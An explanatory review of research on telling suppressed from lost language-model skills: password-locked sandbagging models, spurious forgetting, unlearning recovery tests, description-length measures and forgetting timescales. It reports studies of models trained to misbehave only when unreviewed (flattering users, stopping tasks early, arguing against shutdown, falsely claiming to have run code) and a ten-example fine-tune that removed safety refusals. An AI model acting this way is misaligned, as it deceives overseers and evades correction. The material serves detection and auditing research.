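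### What a failed attempt is worth

Locked models are most useful for calibration, which means finding out how often a method works when the skill is known to be there. Suppose a tester fails to restore skill Y with 100 examples, having thought beforehand that there was an even chance that it could be done. If the same method restores 95% of known hidden skills at that budget, the chance that Y is restorable falls to:

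(0.5 × 0.05) / (0.5 × 0.05 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 5%

The 1 in the formula is the chance of failing when Y can't be restored with 100 examples. If the method restores only 30% of known hidden skills, the same calculation gives 41%, and the tester has learned very little from the failure.

The success rate has to apply to the kind of suppression in question. If the method restores 95% of locked skills but only half of the skills that alignment training suppresses by accident, the chance that Y is restorable is still 33% after the method fails to restore it.

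The best way to restore a hidden skill seems to depend on how it was hidden. In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), two password-locked Mistral models scored 57.8% and 51.4% with five worked examples in the prompt, but averaged only 28.2% (±17 points over five trials) and 17.8% after fine-tuning of all their weights. A third model had its skill hidden by circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's internal activations instead of tying good answers to a password. It scored 26.8% with examples in the prompt and 58.4% after fine-tuning, so a tester who had calibrated on the password-locked models would have picked the wrong method for it. Fine-tuning also restored the locked skills less easily than in the 2024 experiments.

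### How accidental losses differ

Accidental losses can be as large as deliberate ones. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that ordinary fine-tuning on a new task lowered scores on general capabilities by an average of 33.2 points. After Qwen3-8B was fine-tuned to handle questions about nutrition, the share of non-food queries it acknowledged fell from 99.6% to 10.7%. These models have no password, so there is no direct way to check how much of the old capability remains.

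Locked skills are probably easier to restore because the model keeps practising them during the training that hides them. Half of the data that Greenblatt and colleagues used for locking was strong answers with the password. In the coding experiment, the model saw such answers to about 1,500 problems on each of eight passes. Such practice also prevents ordinary forgetting. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training for this purpose, and Marek and colleagues found that even the model's own text could replace the original data. Alignment training without such practice may damage a skill that a lock would have preserved.

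A lock can also depend on one simple condition, the presence of a password, whereas an accidental drop in performance may depend on the prompt in more complicated ways. Greenblatt and colleagues add that they trained their strong models specifically on the hidden tasks. Good answers may therefore have been easier to elicit than they would be for a skill that a model had learned incidentally during pretraining.

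The researchers tested one version of this worry with small models that apply a series of simple functions to four numbers. Some models learned all the functions first and were locked afterwards, while others were trained in the locked state from the beginning. The second group needed two to four times as much data to unlock. Locking with more data also made models harder to unlock. The amount of data needed to restore a skill therefore depends on how it was hidden, although even the hardest of these models to unlock needed fairly few examples.

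### Spurious forgetting

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, studied a loss that nobody had designed to be reversible. They invented 200,000 people, each with a birthday, a birth city, a university, a major, an employer and a place of work. They trained a language model from scratch on biographies of 100,000 of these people. In Task 0, they taught it to answer questions about those 100,000. In Task 1, they taught it to answer the same kinds of questions about 20,000 people it had never seen.

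Accuracy on Task 0 fell from nearly 100% to around 10% within the first 150 gradient steps of Task 1. By then, the model had trained on about 7,200 of the 120,000 new question-answer pairs. At a tenth of the learning rate, a similar drop took about 1,000 steps rather than 200, so the speed of forgetting, like the speed of recovery, depends on the training settings.

To find out what remained, the researchers saved copies of the model at many points in training, fine-tuned each for one pass on half of the Task 0 data, and tested it on the people in the other half. They had chosen nearly all the facts at random, so learning one person's birthday doesn't help a model predict another's. A model that had lost the facts would therefore have scored close to zero. Copies from the first 150 steps of Task 1 recovered to nearly 100%, and a copy from the end of Task 1 recovered to 96%, up from about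 20%.

The percentage before recovery is the average probability that the model gave to the first token of the right answer, while the percentage afterwards is the share of answers that were entirely correct. The second measure is usually stricter, so the change in measure is unlikely to explain the recovery.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the model had mostly lost task alignment and not knowledge. By task alignment they mean the ability to apply existing knowledge to a particular task, which is a different use of the word from "alignment training". They write the relationship as:

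task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge

The plus sign can't mean literal addition, because a model that knows how to answer questions about birthdays but doesn't know any birthdays would score close to zero. But the experiment supports the distinction well. The recovery examples could not have supplied the facts in the test, so those facts must already have been in the weights.

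#### Half the data is a large budget

Task 0 covered at least 50,000 people with six questions each, so half of it is at least 150,000 question-answer pairs. If recovery used the same batch size as the rest of the fine-tuning, one pass over that half took more than 3,000 gradient steps, at least 20 times the 150 steps that did most of the damage. With a target of 95%, the skill counts as suppressed for a budget of 150,000 examples or somewhat more, but with a target of 99%, it counts as lost by the end of Task 1 even with that budget. The experiment doesn't show whether the skill was lost or suppressed for a budget of ten or 1,000 examples.

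Zheng and colleagues formally define forgetting as spurious if performance drops and some further training, on data that shares no knowledge with the old task, restores the original performance. This definition also puts no limit on the amount of data, so it covers a model that needs ten examples to recover as well as one that needs a million.

Task 1 used the same kinds of questions as Task 0, so the model was trained on the format throughout, yet its answers about the old people stayed mostly wrong. Restoring the correct answers must have taken more than a reminder of the format, and could have taken thousands of examples. If Task 1 had only disturbed the habit of answering questions about the old people, a few dozen examples might have been enough.

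When the researchers tried to prevent forgetting by mixing 20% of the old data into Task 1, accuracy on Task 0 ended at 76.9%. Keeping 50% raised this only to 80.6%. The small gain from two and a half times as many distinct examples suggests that most of the 150,000 pairs in the recovery experiment may have been unnecessary. But half of every batch came from the old data in both cases, so the model got the same amount of practice, and preventing a loss is different from reversing one. Repeating the recovery experiment with ten, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs would show roughly how many are needed, and it would take less training than the original run.

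#### Recovery without any old examples

Zheng and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the eight tasks of the TRACE benchmark, one after another. The second task was to classify the tone of financial statements, and the model scored 71.3% on it right after training. After the fifth task, a set of science questions, its score on the financial statements was zero. After the sixth task, arithmetic, that score was back to 62.4%, although the model had seen no more financial statements.

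Even random guesses would get some classifications right, so a score of zero suggests that the model was answering in the wrong format. The model needed no examples of the old task to reach the 60% target, but it did have to train on another whole task, which a count of old examples leaves out. Training on later tasks never restored the skill to the 70% target, and the model's final score on the old task was 56.4%.

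Other skills on TRACE didn't recover. The model answered 59.3% of the science questions correctly after training on them, 24.5% after one more task, and 23.9% at the end. This drop may be spurious too, but the recovery on financial statements isn't evidence that it is. To find out, somebody would have to try restoring the science skill with training examples.

#### Ten examples of refusing

Zheng and colleagues' smallest recovery budget was for a safety behaviour that alignment training had produced and later training removed. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on ten examples of a perfectly obedient assistant, none of them openly harmful. All ten examples were in one batch, so ten passes made ten gradient steps. The jailbreak rate, the share of harmful requests that the model fails to refuse, rose from 0% to 99.8%.

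The researchers then collected ten other harmful requests, had the original model write refusals to them, and fine-tuned the damaged model on these examples for another ten steps. The jailbreak rate fell to 0.8%. None of the ten requests came from the test set, so the model wasn't repeating memorised replies.

Restoring refusal therefore took at most ten examples, but refusal is easy to teach, and a model that refuses everything would have a jailbreak rate of zero. One of the ten requests was "How can I legally evict a tenant?", which the original model had mistaken for a question about illegal eviction and refused. Testing the restored model on harmless requests would show whether it could again tell them from harmful ones or had only learned to refuse. The never-trained control would be a model without any safety training, fine-tuned on the same ten refusals.

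## Telling a restored skill from a newly taught one

Training on ten refusals made the jailbroken Llama-2 refuse again, but it might also have taught a model to refuse for the first time. The main objection to every criterion based on training is that the training may supply the skill it is meant to uncover. A higher score after fine-tuning is consistent with both elicitation, where the skill was already in the weights, and teaching, where the model learned it from the examples.

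A matched control model that was never trained on the skill would answer the objection, but nobody can build one for most broad skills. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that don't require such a control.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

The most direct method is to retrain the model on examples that reveal nothing about the test questions. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed such a test for unlearning. They take a set of facts, none of which helps anyone guess another, and split it at random into two parts, T and V. They apply an unlearning method to both parts, retrain the model on T alone and test it on V. If the model gets V right, it must have kept those facts, since T could not have supplied them. Zheng and colleagues' recovery experiment with invented biographies relied on the same reasoning.

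The test comes from a strict definition of removal. Suppose that the World Health Organization had begun in 1949 and not in 1948. If unlearning really removes the date, then the weights it leaves behind should be the same in both cases, apart from the randomness of training. In symbols, where Y is the answer and U(θ) is the model's weights after unlearning:

I(U(θ) ; Y) = 0

Here I is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing the weights does not help work out the answer. High accuracy on V shows that I is above zero.

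Deeb and Roger ran the test mainly on Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, using 628 facts in T and 157 in V. Three of their four datasets held facts from pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, exam questions from separate subject areas, and questions about biology and computer security that could help an attacker. They tried three unlearning methods. One increases the model's error on the facts, one disrupts its internal activations when it reads about them, and one trains it on wrong answers. They measured the result as:

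recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after retraining on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method, as long as unlearning reduced the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by no more than 5%. In one experiment, stronger unlearning reduced that accuracy to 25%, but retraining on T still restored high accuracy on the historical dates.

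The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge survived, because the questions had four options and a model that guesses gets 25% of them right. If the original model scored 60%, guessing alone would give a recovery rate of 42%. A rate of 88% would mean a score of 52.8%. Subtracting the 25 points for guessing from both scores lowers the rate to 79%, which would still mean that most of the knowledge survived.

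The fourth dataset consisted of invented people and their birth years, which the researchers first taught the model by fine-tuning. The recovery rate for these facts stayed high after the method that disrupts activations but was below 35% after the other two. A model that had never seen the birth years got at most 31.2% right after training on T. This is close to guessing, so T contained very little information about V. If the original model knew nearly all the birth years, a recovery rate below 35% is also close to guessing.

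Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They have only one dataset of this kind, but the difference between fine-tuned and pretrained knowledge matters for an alignment tax because most of the skills at stake come from pretraining. Experiments on invented facts may exaggerate how easily a model loses what it learned in pretraining.

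The test is also sensitive to small flaws in the data. In an early version of the birthday dataset, a few names appeared twice with different birth years, and retraining did recover the facts. The result changed when Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer asked about them. They don't explain why a few duplicates had such a large effect.

A low score on V is weaker evidence than a high one, because training on T can restore V only if whatever blocks the facts in T also blocks the facts in V. To see how much this matters, Deeb and Roger built a model that had to hide some people's birthdays while still giving other people's. They stored the birthdays in the first half of the model's layers and changed only the second half during unlearning, so the facts had to still be there. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on T raised it to 83%. But if a model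 hid every fact in a different place, they would expect the method to miss facts still in the weights.

#### Why a procedure can't be split

Knowing the birthdays of 628 people doesn't help a model work out anyone else's, but a model that had never learned to add could pick up the method from 628 worked additions in T and then pass the test on V. Deeb and Roger removed skill-based questions from their security dataset for this reason, and they say that such a test would be hard to construct for coding.

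Some skills are partly collections of facts. To translate French, a model has to know thousands of separate words as well as the grammar that connects them. A tester could fine-tune the model on one set of sentences and test it on others whose important words do not appear in the first set. If the model translates "pamplemousse" as "grapefruit" without having seen either word in fine-tuning, it must have kept that part of its vocabulary. The tester would have to leave out words that resemble their English translations, since a model could guess them. But the test would not show whether the model had kept its knowledge of grammar or learned it from the fine-tuning examples.

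For a pure procedure, a tester can make the test harder than the training, for example by training on two-digit sums and testing on ten-digit ones. This helps only if training on two-digit sums would not itself teach the general method, and checking that still requires a never-trained control.

### Counting what the model learns from the examples

If some teaching is unavoidable, a tester can try to measure how much of it took place. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose doing this in bits. Each training example has an input, such as a question, and a label, which is the right answer. As in Vergara-Browne and colleagues' measure of task complexity, a label to which the model gives probability p costs −log₂(p) bits. The calculation goes like this:

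1. Before training on the first example, record how many bits its label costs under the current model.
2. Train on that example.
3. Do the same for every other example, always recording the cost before the model trains on it, and add up the costs.
4. Train for more passes if this helps, and then measure the final model's average cost per label on new examples.
5. Multiply this average by the number of training examples, and subtract the result from the total in step 3.

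The result is the excess description length, or EDL. With n examples:

EDL = (cost₁ + cost₂ + … + costₙ) − n × final cost per new label

The first part can be understood as the total length of a message that sends the labels to somebody who already has the questions and an identical copy of the starting model. After each label arrives, both sides take the same training step, so their models stay identical and later labels take fewer bits to send. The second part is the length of a message that sends the same number of new labels using the final model. Subtracting this from the first part removes what remains unpredictable after training and leaves the information that the model has absorbed and can use on new questions.

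#### A latent skill and an absent one

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every question has 16 possible answers and that two models both start by guessing, so each label initially takes log₂(16) = 4 bits to encode. One model has the skill in latent form. Its first label takes 4 bits, its second takes 1, and every later label takes 0.5. The other model has to learn the skill. Its labels take 4 bits each for the first 16 examples, 3 for the next 16, 2 for the next 16, 1 for the next 16, and 0.5 after that. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model trains on each example once, and a new label takes as many bits as the next label in the sequence would.

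| Examples | Latent skill: total cost | Latent skill: cost per new label | Latent skill: EDL | Absent skill: total cost | Absent skill: cost per new label | Absent skill: EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.5 | 4 | 32 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 | 20 | 0.5 | 4 | 112 | 2 | 48 |
| 64 | 36 | 0.5 | 4 | 160 | 0.5 | 128 |
| 128 | 68 | 0.5 | 4 | 192 | 0.5 | 128 |

After 64 examples, both models give the right answer a probability of about 71%, which is a loss of 0.5 bits. The model with the latent skill absorbed 4 bits to get there, and the other absorbed 128. If the second model is a suitable never-trained control, the savings in bits are 1 − 4/128, or about 97%.

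The total description length of the labels would be misleading on its own, because it nearly doubles for the latent skill between 64 and 128 examples, although the model learns nothing more. A low EDL can be misleading too. After eight examples, EDL is lower for the absent skill than for the latent one because the model without the skill hasn't learned anything yet. A low EDL suggests elicitation only when performance has also improved a lot.

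Donoway and colleagues also look at EDL per example, which in the table falls steadily for the latent skill, from 3 bits to 0.03. For the absent skill, it rises from zero to 2 bits at 64 examples and then falls to 1. They derive the rise from a simple model in which a task has K separate parts and the learner needs to see each part once. EDL per example then peaks after about 1.8 × K examples, so a task with 100 parts would peak at around 180. A rising curve doesn't prove that the skill was absent, because a latent skill could produce the same curve if each of its parts needed its own reminder.

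#### Random labels, single examples and formats

A model trained on random labels learns nothing that helps with new questions. In the invented case, encoding 64 random labels takes 256 bits. The final model still needs 4 bits for each new label, or 256 bits for 64 of them, so EDL is zero. A model that memorises random labels may become confidently wrong about new ones, which would make EDL negative. A tester can therefore check the procedure by shuffling the labels. If EDL stays well above zero, the model must be finding some pattern that the shuffling should have removed.

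A single example can make a large difference without containing much information. A model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reasonably reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". Suppose it has eight equally likely ways of reading such questions, each leading to a different reply. The label "4" then provides log₂(8) = 3 bits, enough to identify which reading to use for every later sum. Seeing that label could raise the model's score from 12.5% to near 100% without teaching it any arithmetic. This may be what happened when one transcript unlocked a sandbagging model.

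With yes-or-no labels, one example adds at most 1 bit of information on average, so finding the right reading out of eight takes at least three examples on average. Donoway and colleagues state that any single example adds at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels, but strictly this limit holds only on average. If seven of the eight readings predict "no" and the label is "yes", that one label provides 3 bits and identifies the right reading.

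Learning a format can make an absent skill look latent. Suppose every answer in the table has to begin with "The answer is", and encoding these words takes 6 bits in the first example and none afterwards. For the absent skill, EDL per example is then 6 bits after one example, 0.75 after eight and 1.7 after 32. A tester who stopped at eight examples would see only the fall and might conclude that training was bringing out a latent skill. Donoway and colleagues recommend counting only the tokens that contain the answer. Testers can also teach the model the format separately beforehand.

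#### What the theory leaves open

The theory sets no threshold in bits between elicitation and teaching. EDL also depends on the training settings. If a low learning rate kept the latent skill's first ten labels at 4 bits each, and the rest took 0.5 bits each as before, EDL would be 35 bits, almost nine times as high, for the same model and skill. Comparing two models is therefore meaningful only if the settings suit both. So far, the theory covers supervised fine-tuning but not reinforcement learning or preference training.

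In a preview of results from a companion study of Llama, Qwen and a model trained on simple stories, Donoway and colleagues report both kinds of curve. EDL per token fell steadily when training elicited a skill and rose at first when training taught one. In the most informative experiment, they first taught a model a skill such as multiplication in another notation, which reduced the information it needed for the target task by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. Because they controlled whether the model had the skill, the difference is good evidence that the measure responds to prior knowledge. The experiment doesn't show how the measure behaves on a skill that alignment training has partly damaged.

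### Letting only a few weights change

Another approach limits how much training can add to the model. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper led by Donoway, tested how many parameters fine-tuning needs to change. Training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and the fully fine-tuned one. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands of parameters.

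Even at 32 bits each, 100 parameters can store only 400 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph. Training could not have fitted a skill like general mathematical reasoning into that space, so whatever the model gained must have relied almost entirely on what was already in its weights. Some of the gain could still have come from learning the answer format, which fits easily into 400 bytes. With 10,000 parameters, the limit is 40,000 bytes, which is enough for a small procedure, so the argument is weaker.

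Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, turned this idea into a test. They were looking for hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, that a model shows only in unusual situations. They fine-tune the model on blatant examples of the behaviour, usually for 100 steps, and update only a random fraction p of the trainable weights, in most experiments the weights of an adapter. Another language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears on new prompts. Because some behaviours are harder to learn than others, they divide the result by the score after training all the weights for the same number of steps:

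recovered elicitability = score after training a fraction p / score after training all

They then repeat this on control models of similar size that shouldn't have the behaviour, or on control behaviours that the model under test shouldn't have. A hidden behaviour should come close to full strength at a fraction where the controls still fall well short.

#### What the experiments found

In the most controlled experiment, Kane and colleagues trained five copies of Qwen3-8B to misbehave only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review the reply. One flattered users by accepting bad arguments, and the others left out obvious risks, stopped partway through a task, argued against being shut down or recommended tempting quick fixes. Each had a control that always behaved well. Ten prompting attacks, each tried on every model, drew out the bad behaviour about equally often from the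 misbehaving models and the controls.

After fine-tuning 5% of the weights, the model with the hidden behaviour showed it more strongly than its control in all five pairs. For most behaviours, the difference was largest with 3% to 10% of the weights, but for stopping partway it was largest with 10% to 50%. The misbehaving models had trained on about 7,200 examples and their controls on about 3,600, so the extra training could explain some of the difference. A second experiment, which compared the five misbehaving models with one another, makes this less likely. At 5%, four of them recovered their own behaviour almost fully but not the other four behaviours.

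The training examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly. Kane and colleagues tested seven models from AuditBench, a collection of models with deliberately hidden behaviours. One had learned to be sceptical of AI legislation, and they trained it on replies that dismissed safety checks and argued for releasing powerful models quickly. The seven models differed most clearly from the original Qwen3-14B with 10% to 20% of the adapter's weights. But they chose these seven partly because the models already showed their behaviour clearly, so others in the collection might be harder to detect.

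They also tested behaviours that nobody had planted. Google's Gemma3-27b-it tends to express distress after several turns of conversation. In one comparison, it recovered its full level of distress with 15% to 25% of the adapter's weights, while two control models did not. In another, it recovered with 5%, but needed at least 25% to learn to answer in Greek or fill its replies with birds. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the hidden behaviour was claiming to have run code that it hadn't. An earlier automated search had found prompts that triggered this but none that made the model lash out or recommend hard drugs. With 5% of the weights, recovered elicitability was 0.64 for the false claims about code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours.

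#### What could produce the same pattern

The control behaviours may be harder to learn. Qwen's developers presumably trained it not to recommend hard drugs, so fine-tuning would have to overcome that training. Teaching it to falsely claim to have run code may involve much less to overcome. Dividing by the score after full training only partly corrects for this, since two behaviours can reach the same score when all the weights are trained but need very different numbers of weights to reach it.

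The ratio also leaves out the starting score. If a behaviour scores 20 before training, 30 after training a few weights and 80 after training all of them, recovered elicitability is 30/80, or 0.38. But training a few weights produced only 10 of the 60 points gained, or 17%. The two calculations nearly agree when a behaviour starts near zero, but an aligned model may still score 40% on a suppressed skill.

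Limiting the number of trainable weights also slows teaching more than it prevents it. In an adapter with 20 million weights, 5% is still a million, which could store 2 million bytes at 16 bits each. That is 5,000 times the 400 bytes that 100 parameters can store. The test therefore depends on the controls to show that new behaviours take longer to learn.

No single fraction suits every case, either. With too few weights the model learns nothing, and with too many it learns any behaviour, hidden or not. The best range varied between experiments, so a tester who tries several fractions and reports the one with the largest difference will exaggerate that difference. Testers would do better to set the fraction beforehand on models whose hidden skill is known, such as those that Greenblatt and colleagues locked with a password. Kane and colleagues haven't established how often their method misses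 a hidden behaviour or falsely detects one, and they don't claim it is a reliable auditing tool.

These experiments measured how inclined the models were to flatter a user or stop a task early, which all of them could presumably do. Applying the method to an alignment tax would also require measuring ability, because a model that is inclined to add can still get the sum wrong. A test for a lost skill would have to compare the aligned model with a never-trained control at the same fraction, scoring both on correct answers.

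### What the model could already produce

The remaining approach is to examine the model before the extra training. If it could already produce the behaviour, the training probably made the behaviour more likely rather than creating it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) defines a model's accessible support as the behaviours it can practically produce within finite budgets for sampling, search, training and departure from the original model. Training elicits a capability if it makes behaviours within this set more reliable, and creates one if it adds behaviours to the set.

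One account describes four situations. A behaviour may already be common, so that training only stabilises it. It may be rare but turn up in repeated samples. It may require a series of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling almost never completes. Or the model may give it no probability, in which case learning it requires new information from outside the model. On this account, neither supervised fine-tuning nor reinforcement learning always elicits old behaviours or always creates new ones. Fine-tuning on solutions from a stronger model can add new behaviours, while reinforcement learning that stays close to the original model may only bring out old ones.

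The argument rests on a formula for the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a penalty of strength β on drift. For two possible answers, a and b, with rewards R(a) and R(b):

new odds of a against b = old odds × exp((R(a) − R(b)) / β)

Training therefore multiplies the old odds by a finite number. Li and Liu borrow their vocabulary from physics, where free energy combines energy with entropy in a similar way. They treat negative reward as energy, so training favours low-energy answers but penalises moving away from the original probabilities. They don't claim that a language model is a thermodynamic system.

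#### One chance in a trillion

Now suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability 10⁻¹². If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the formula makes correct answers as likely as wrong ones when 1/β = ln(10¹²) ≈ 27.6, or β ≈ 0.036. Mathematically, this is just a change in the odds. The formula breaks down only when the probability is exactly zero, and language models give at least a tiny probability to almost any sequence of tokens, so the formula can't show where elicitation ends.

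Training can reward a correct answer only after the model produces one. In 32,000 samples, the chance of finding one is about 3 in 100 million. A tester would need about 3 trillion samples for a 95% chance, so the behaviour is accessible with a budget of 10 trillion samples but not with a million. Li and Liu accept that accessible support depends on the budget, as well as on how the tester samples and scores the answers. They call it a diagnostic concept and say there is no single correct way to estimate it.

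Checking each step greatly reduces the number of attempts a model needs. Suppose that the solution has 12 steps and that the model gets each one right a tenth of the time if the previous steps are correct. The chance of getting all 12 right in a single attempt is again one in a trillion. If a checker can confirm each step before the model goes on, the model needs about ten attempts per step, or 120 in all. Li and Liu would place this closer to creation, because the search changes how the model arrives at an answer. But the model wrote every correct step, and the checker only chose among its attempts. Choosing one possibility in ten takes about 3.3 bits of information, so 12 choices take about 40 bits.

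Showing the model the answer would take about the same amount of information. If only one text is correct, a label with a probability of one in a trillion carries 40 bits. So a behaviour can be far too unlikely to find by sampling, even though a few bytes of hints would produce it.

The relevant probability is the combined probability of all correct solutions, rather than the probability of one exact text. If a model gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of 70%, the chance of producing exactly that answer is about 10⁻³¹. The model may still solve the problem on most attempts, in different words each time, so a tester who looked up the probability of one reference solution would badly underestimate what the model can do. In practice, testers have to estimate the combined probability by sampling answers and checking them.

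#### Applying the idea to a lost skill

To measure an alignment tax, we start from the aligned model and ask how far alignment training has reduced a behaviour that used to be common. Suppose the base model answers correctly 70% of the time, correct answers earn a reward 1 point lower than the alternatives because they look too blunt, and β is 0.1. The formula divides the odds of a correct answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, which leaves about one correct answer in 9,400. A tester with 256 attempts has less than a 3% chance of seeing one. Reversing the reward would still restore the original odds exactly, so the ideal version of this training never destroys a skill, however much it lowers the score.

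Real training doesn't follow the formula exactly. It changes weights that many skills share, and can damage skills unrelated to the reward. The formula also describes only the probabilities of outputs. In Lee and colleagues' Korean experiment, a tester who could only sample outputs would have found almost the same accessible behaviours in the model that had once known Korean and the one that never had, although the first learned Korean much faster.

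Li and Liu's definition can allow for this difference because it includes a training budget. But once a tester uses any of that budget, the training can teach the skill as well as bring it out, so the objection to training-based criteria applies again.

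## Restoring a skill with gradient steps

A tester can also state a training budget in gradient steps. A skill is then suppressed at 200 steps if some run of at most 200 steps brings it up to the target. A step count includes repeated passes over the same data, which a count of distinct examples leaves out. The tester can also compare the number of steps needed to restore a skill with the number that damaged it. Yuan's preference training ruined a sorting skill in 180 steps, and restoring it might take ten steps or 10,000.

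But one step can do far more than another, because the batch size sets how much text a step covers. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three kinds of model, using 2,048, 32,768 and 65,536 tokens per step respectively.

How far the weights move also depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In plain gradient descent, smaller gradients produce smaller weight changes. Language model training usually uses Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so each weight moves by roughly the learning rate at every step, whether its gradient is large or small. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 100 steps in one direction move a weight by about 0.01. Many training runs raise the learning rate gradually at the start. If it rises linearly from zero to 0.0001 over those 100 steps,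 the weight moves about half as far.

"Restored in 50 steps" therefore means little without the learning rate and its schedule, the batch size, the optimiser and the training data.

### A wrapper over the old skill

*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2024) gave an early reason to expect quick recovery. Under its definition, a model has a capability if a single linear layer, trained on the activations at some point in the network, gives the right output, so a model can have a skill that never shows in its answers.

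In one experiment, Jain and colleagues wrote a program for counting one letter directly into the weights of a small transformer, then fine-tuned the model to count a different letter. In the fine-tuning strings, the counts of the two letters always differed by the same amount. If the difference was three, the model could get every answer right by counting the old letter and adding three. Jain and colleagues call an added step like this a wrapper. The model does badly on strings where the difference isn't three, because it never learned to count the new letter.

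"Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks" reports that fine-tuning rarely changed the underlying skill. Deleting a few weights or neurons often restored it. A few gradient steps of "reverse fine-tuning", which means training the model again on data like its original training data, could also restore it. The results were similar for small models that had learned to count from examples and for a language model trained on simple stories.

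These experiments are good evidence that a skill can disappear from a model's answers while remaining almost intact in its weights. But they used small models and fine-tuned them at learning rates well below those of pretraining. They also left open how long the old skill survives if fine-tuning continues.

If the damage is mostly near the output, retraining the output layer alone should repair much of it. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) tests this on models that have learned several tasks in turn. It freezes everything except the layer that turns the final activations into token probabilities, retrains that layer, and splits the forgetting into two parts:

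joint score − ordinary score = (head-only score − ordinary score) + (joint score − head-only score)

The joint score, 96.38, comes from training on all the tasks together. The first bracket is the loss that retraining the output layer recovers, and the second is the loss that remains. If the ordinary score were 40 and the head-only score 80 (both invented), the output layer would account for 40 of the about 56 missing points. Retraining the output layer recovered much, but not all, of the loss for all four training methods in the experiment.

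The part of the skill that doesn't return isn't necessarily lost, since gradient steps on the other layers might recover it too. Some of the part that does return may be new learning, which could be detected by comparison with a control model never trained on the skill.

### Two timescales of forgetting

Luo and colleagues followed fine-tuning for much longer, up to 10 million steps. Their main experiments used transformers with 12.6 million weights and an artificial grammar, so that they knew exactly what the models could forget.

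The grammar builds each string as a tree. The top symbol expands into two symbols, each of those expands into two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. In the main version, every symbol has six possible expansions, which work as synonyms, and one is chosen at random. No two symbols share an expansion, so every string has exactly one tree.

After pretraining, the researchers deleted three of the six expansions of every symbol and fine-tuned the model on strings from the smaller grammar. The deleted expansions stopped appearing in the training data, but no penalty discouraged the model from using them. This is like teaching a model that "car" and "automobile" mean the same thing, then training it only on text that uses "car".

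#### What the model writes and what it can still interpret

To measure behaviour, Luo and colleagues had the model write strings, worked out the parse tree of each one, and calculated the share of expansions that used deleted rules. Before fine-tuning, that share was about half.

To measure what remained inside the model, they took a string x, replaced one of its expansions with a deleted synonym to get a second string x′, and compared the activations from which the model predicts the last token:

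q = average of (1/d) × h(x) · h(x′)

Here h is the list of d activations, rescaled so that they all vary equally. If the model still treats the two expansions as synonyms, q is close to 1. For comparison, the researchers also replaced the symbol with a different one. This gives the value q would have if the model no longer connected the deleted expansion with its old synonyms.

The model soon stopped writing the deleted expansions. At that point q was still close to 1, and when deleted expansions appeared early in a string, the model could still use them to predict the end almost as well as theoretically possible. Both q and this predictive ability began to decline at about the same time, but only after orders of magnitude more steps.

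Suppression started at the lowest level of the tree, where symbols expand into tokens, and worked upwards. With three expansions kept, each level took about √3 times as long as the one below, so the top level took roughly five times as long as the bottom. Luo and colleagues suggest that higher levels correlate less with individual tokens and so produce a weaker training signal. They can justify this only for the lowest level and regard the rest as an open problem.

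They also tried something like a prompt, giving the fine-tuned model the first half of a string, with deleted expansions in it, and letting it write the second half. The model used almost nothing but kept expansions in its half. A tester who relied on such prompts would have counted the deleted rules as lost while the model could still interpret them.

#### Why the two changes depend differently on the learning rate

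Luo and colleagues attribute suppression to consistent movement of the weights in one direction, since successive batches all favour the kept expansions. They attribute the later damage to noise, because each batch is a random sample and also moves the weights in directions unrelated to the task.

With Adam, a weight moves by about η at each step, where η is the learning rate. After t steps in the same direction, it has moved by ηt. If the direction varies at random, most of the movement cancels out and the distance is about η√t. At a learning rate of 0.0001, 10,000 steps move a weight by about 1 in the first case and 0.01 in the second. To move a weight by a distance D therefore takes

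- t = D / η steps with a consistent push, and
- t = (D / η)² steps with random nudges.

The suppression time should thus be proportional to 1/η, and the time until the representations decay should be proportional to 1/η². The researchers ran the experiment at three learning rates, and the curves for all three coincided when rescaled this way. The table gives the number of steps relative to the number at the middle rate.

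| Learning rate | Steps until suppression | Steps until the representations decay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0003 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.00003 | 3.3 | 11 |

If a developer fine-tunes at a third of the learning rate for three times as many steps, suppression goes as far as before, but the slow decay goes only a third as far, because 3 × (1/3)² = 1/3. This could explain why lower learning rates did less harm to old skills in Marek and colleagues' experiments. No single formula converts steps at one learning rate into steps at another, because multiplying steps by the learning rate works for suppression but not for decay.

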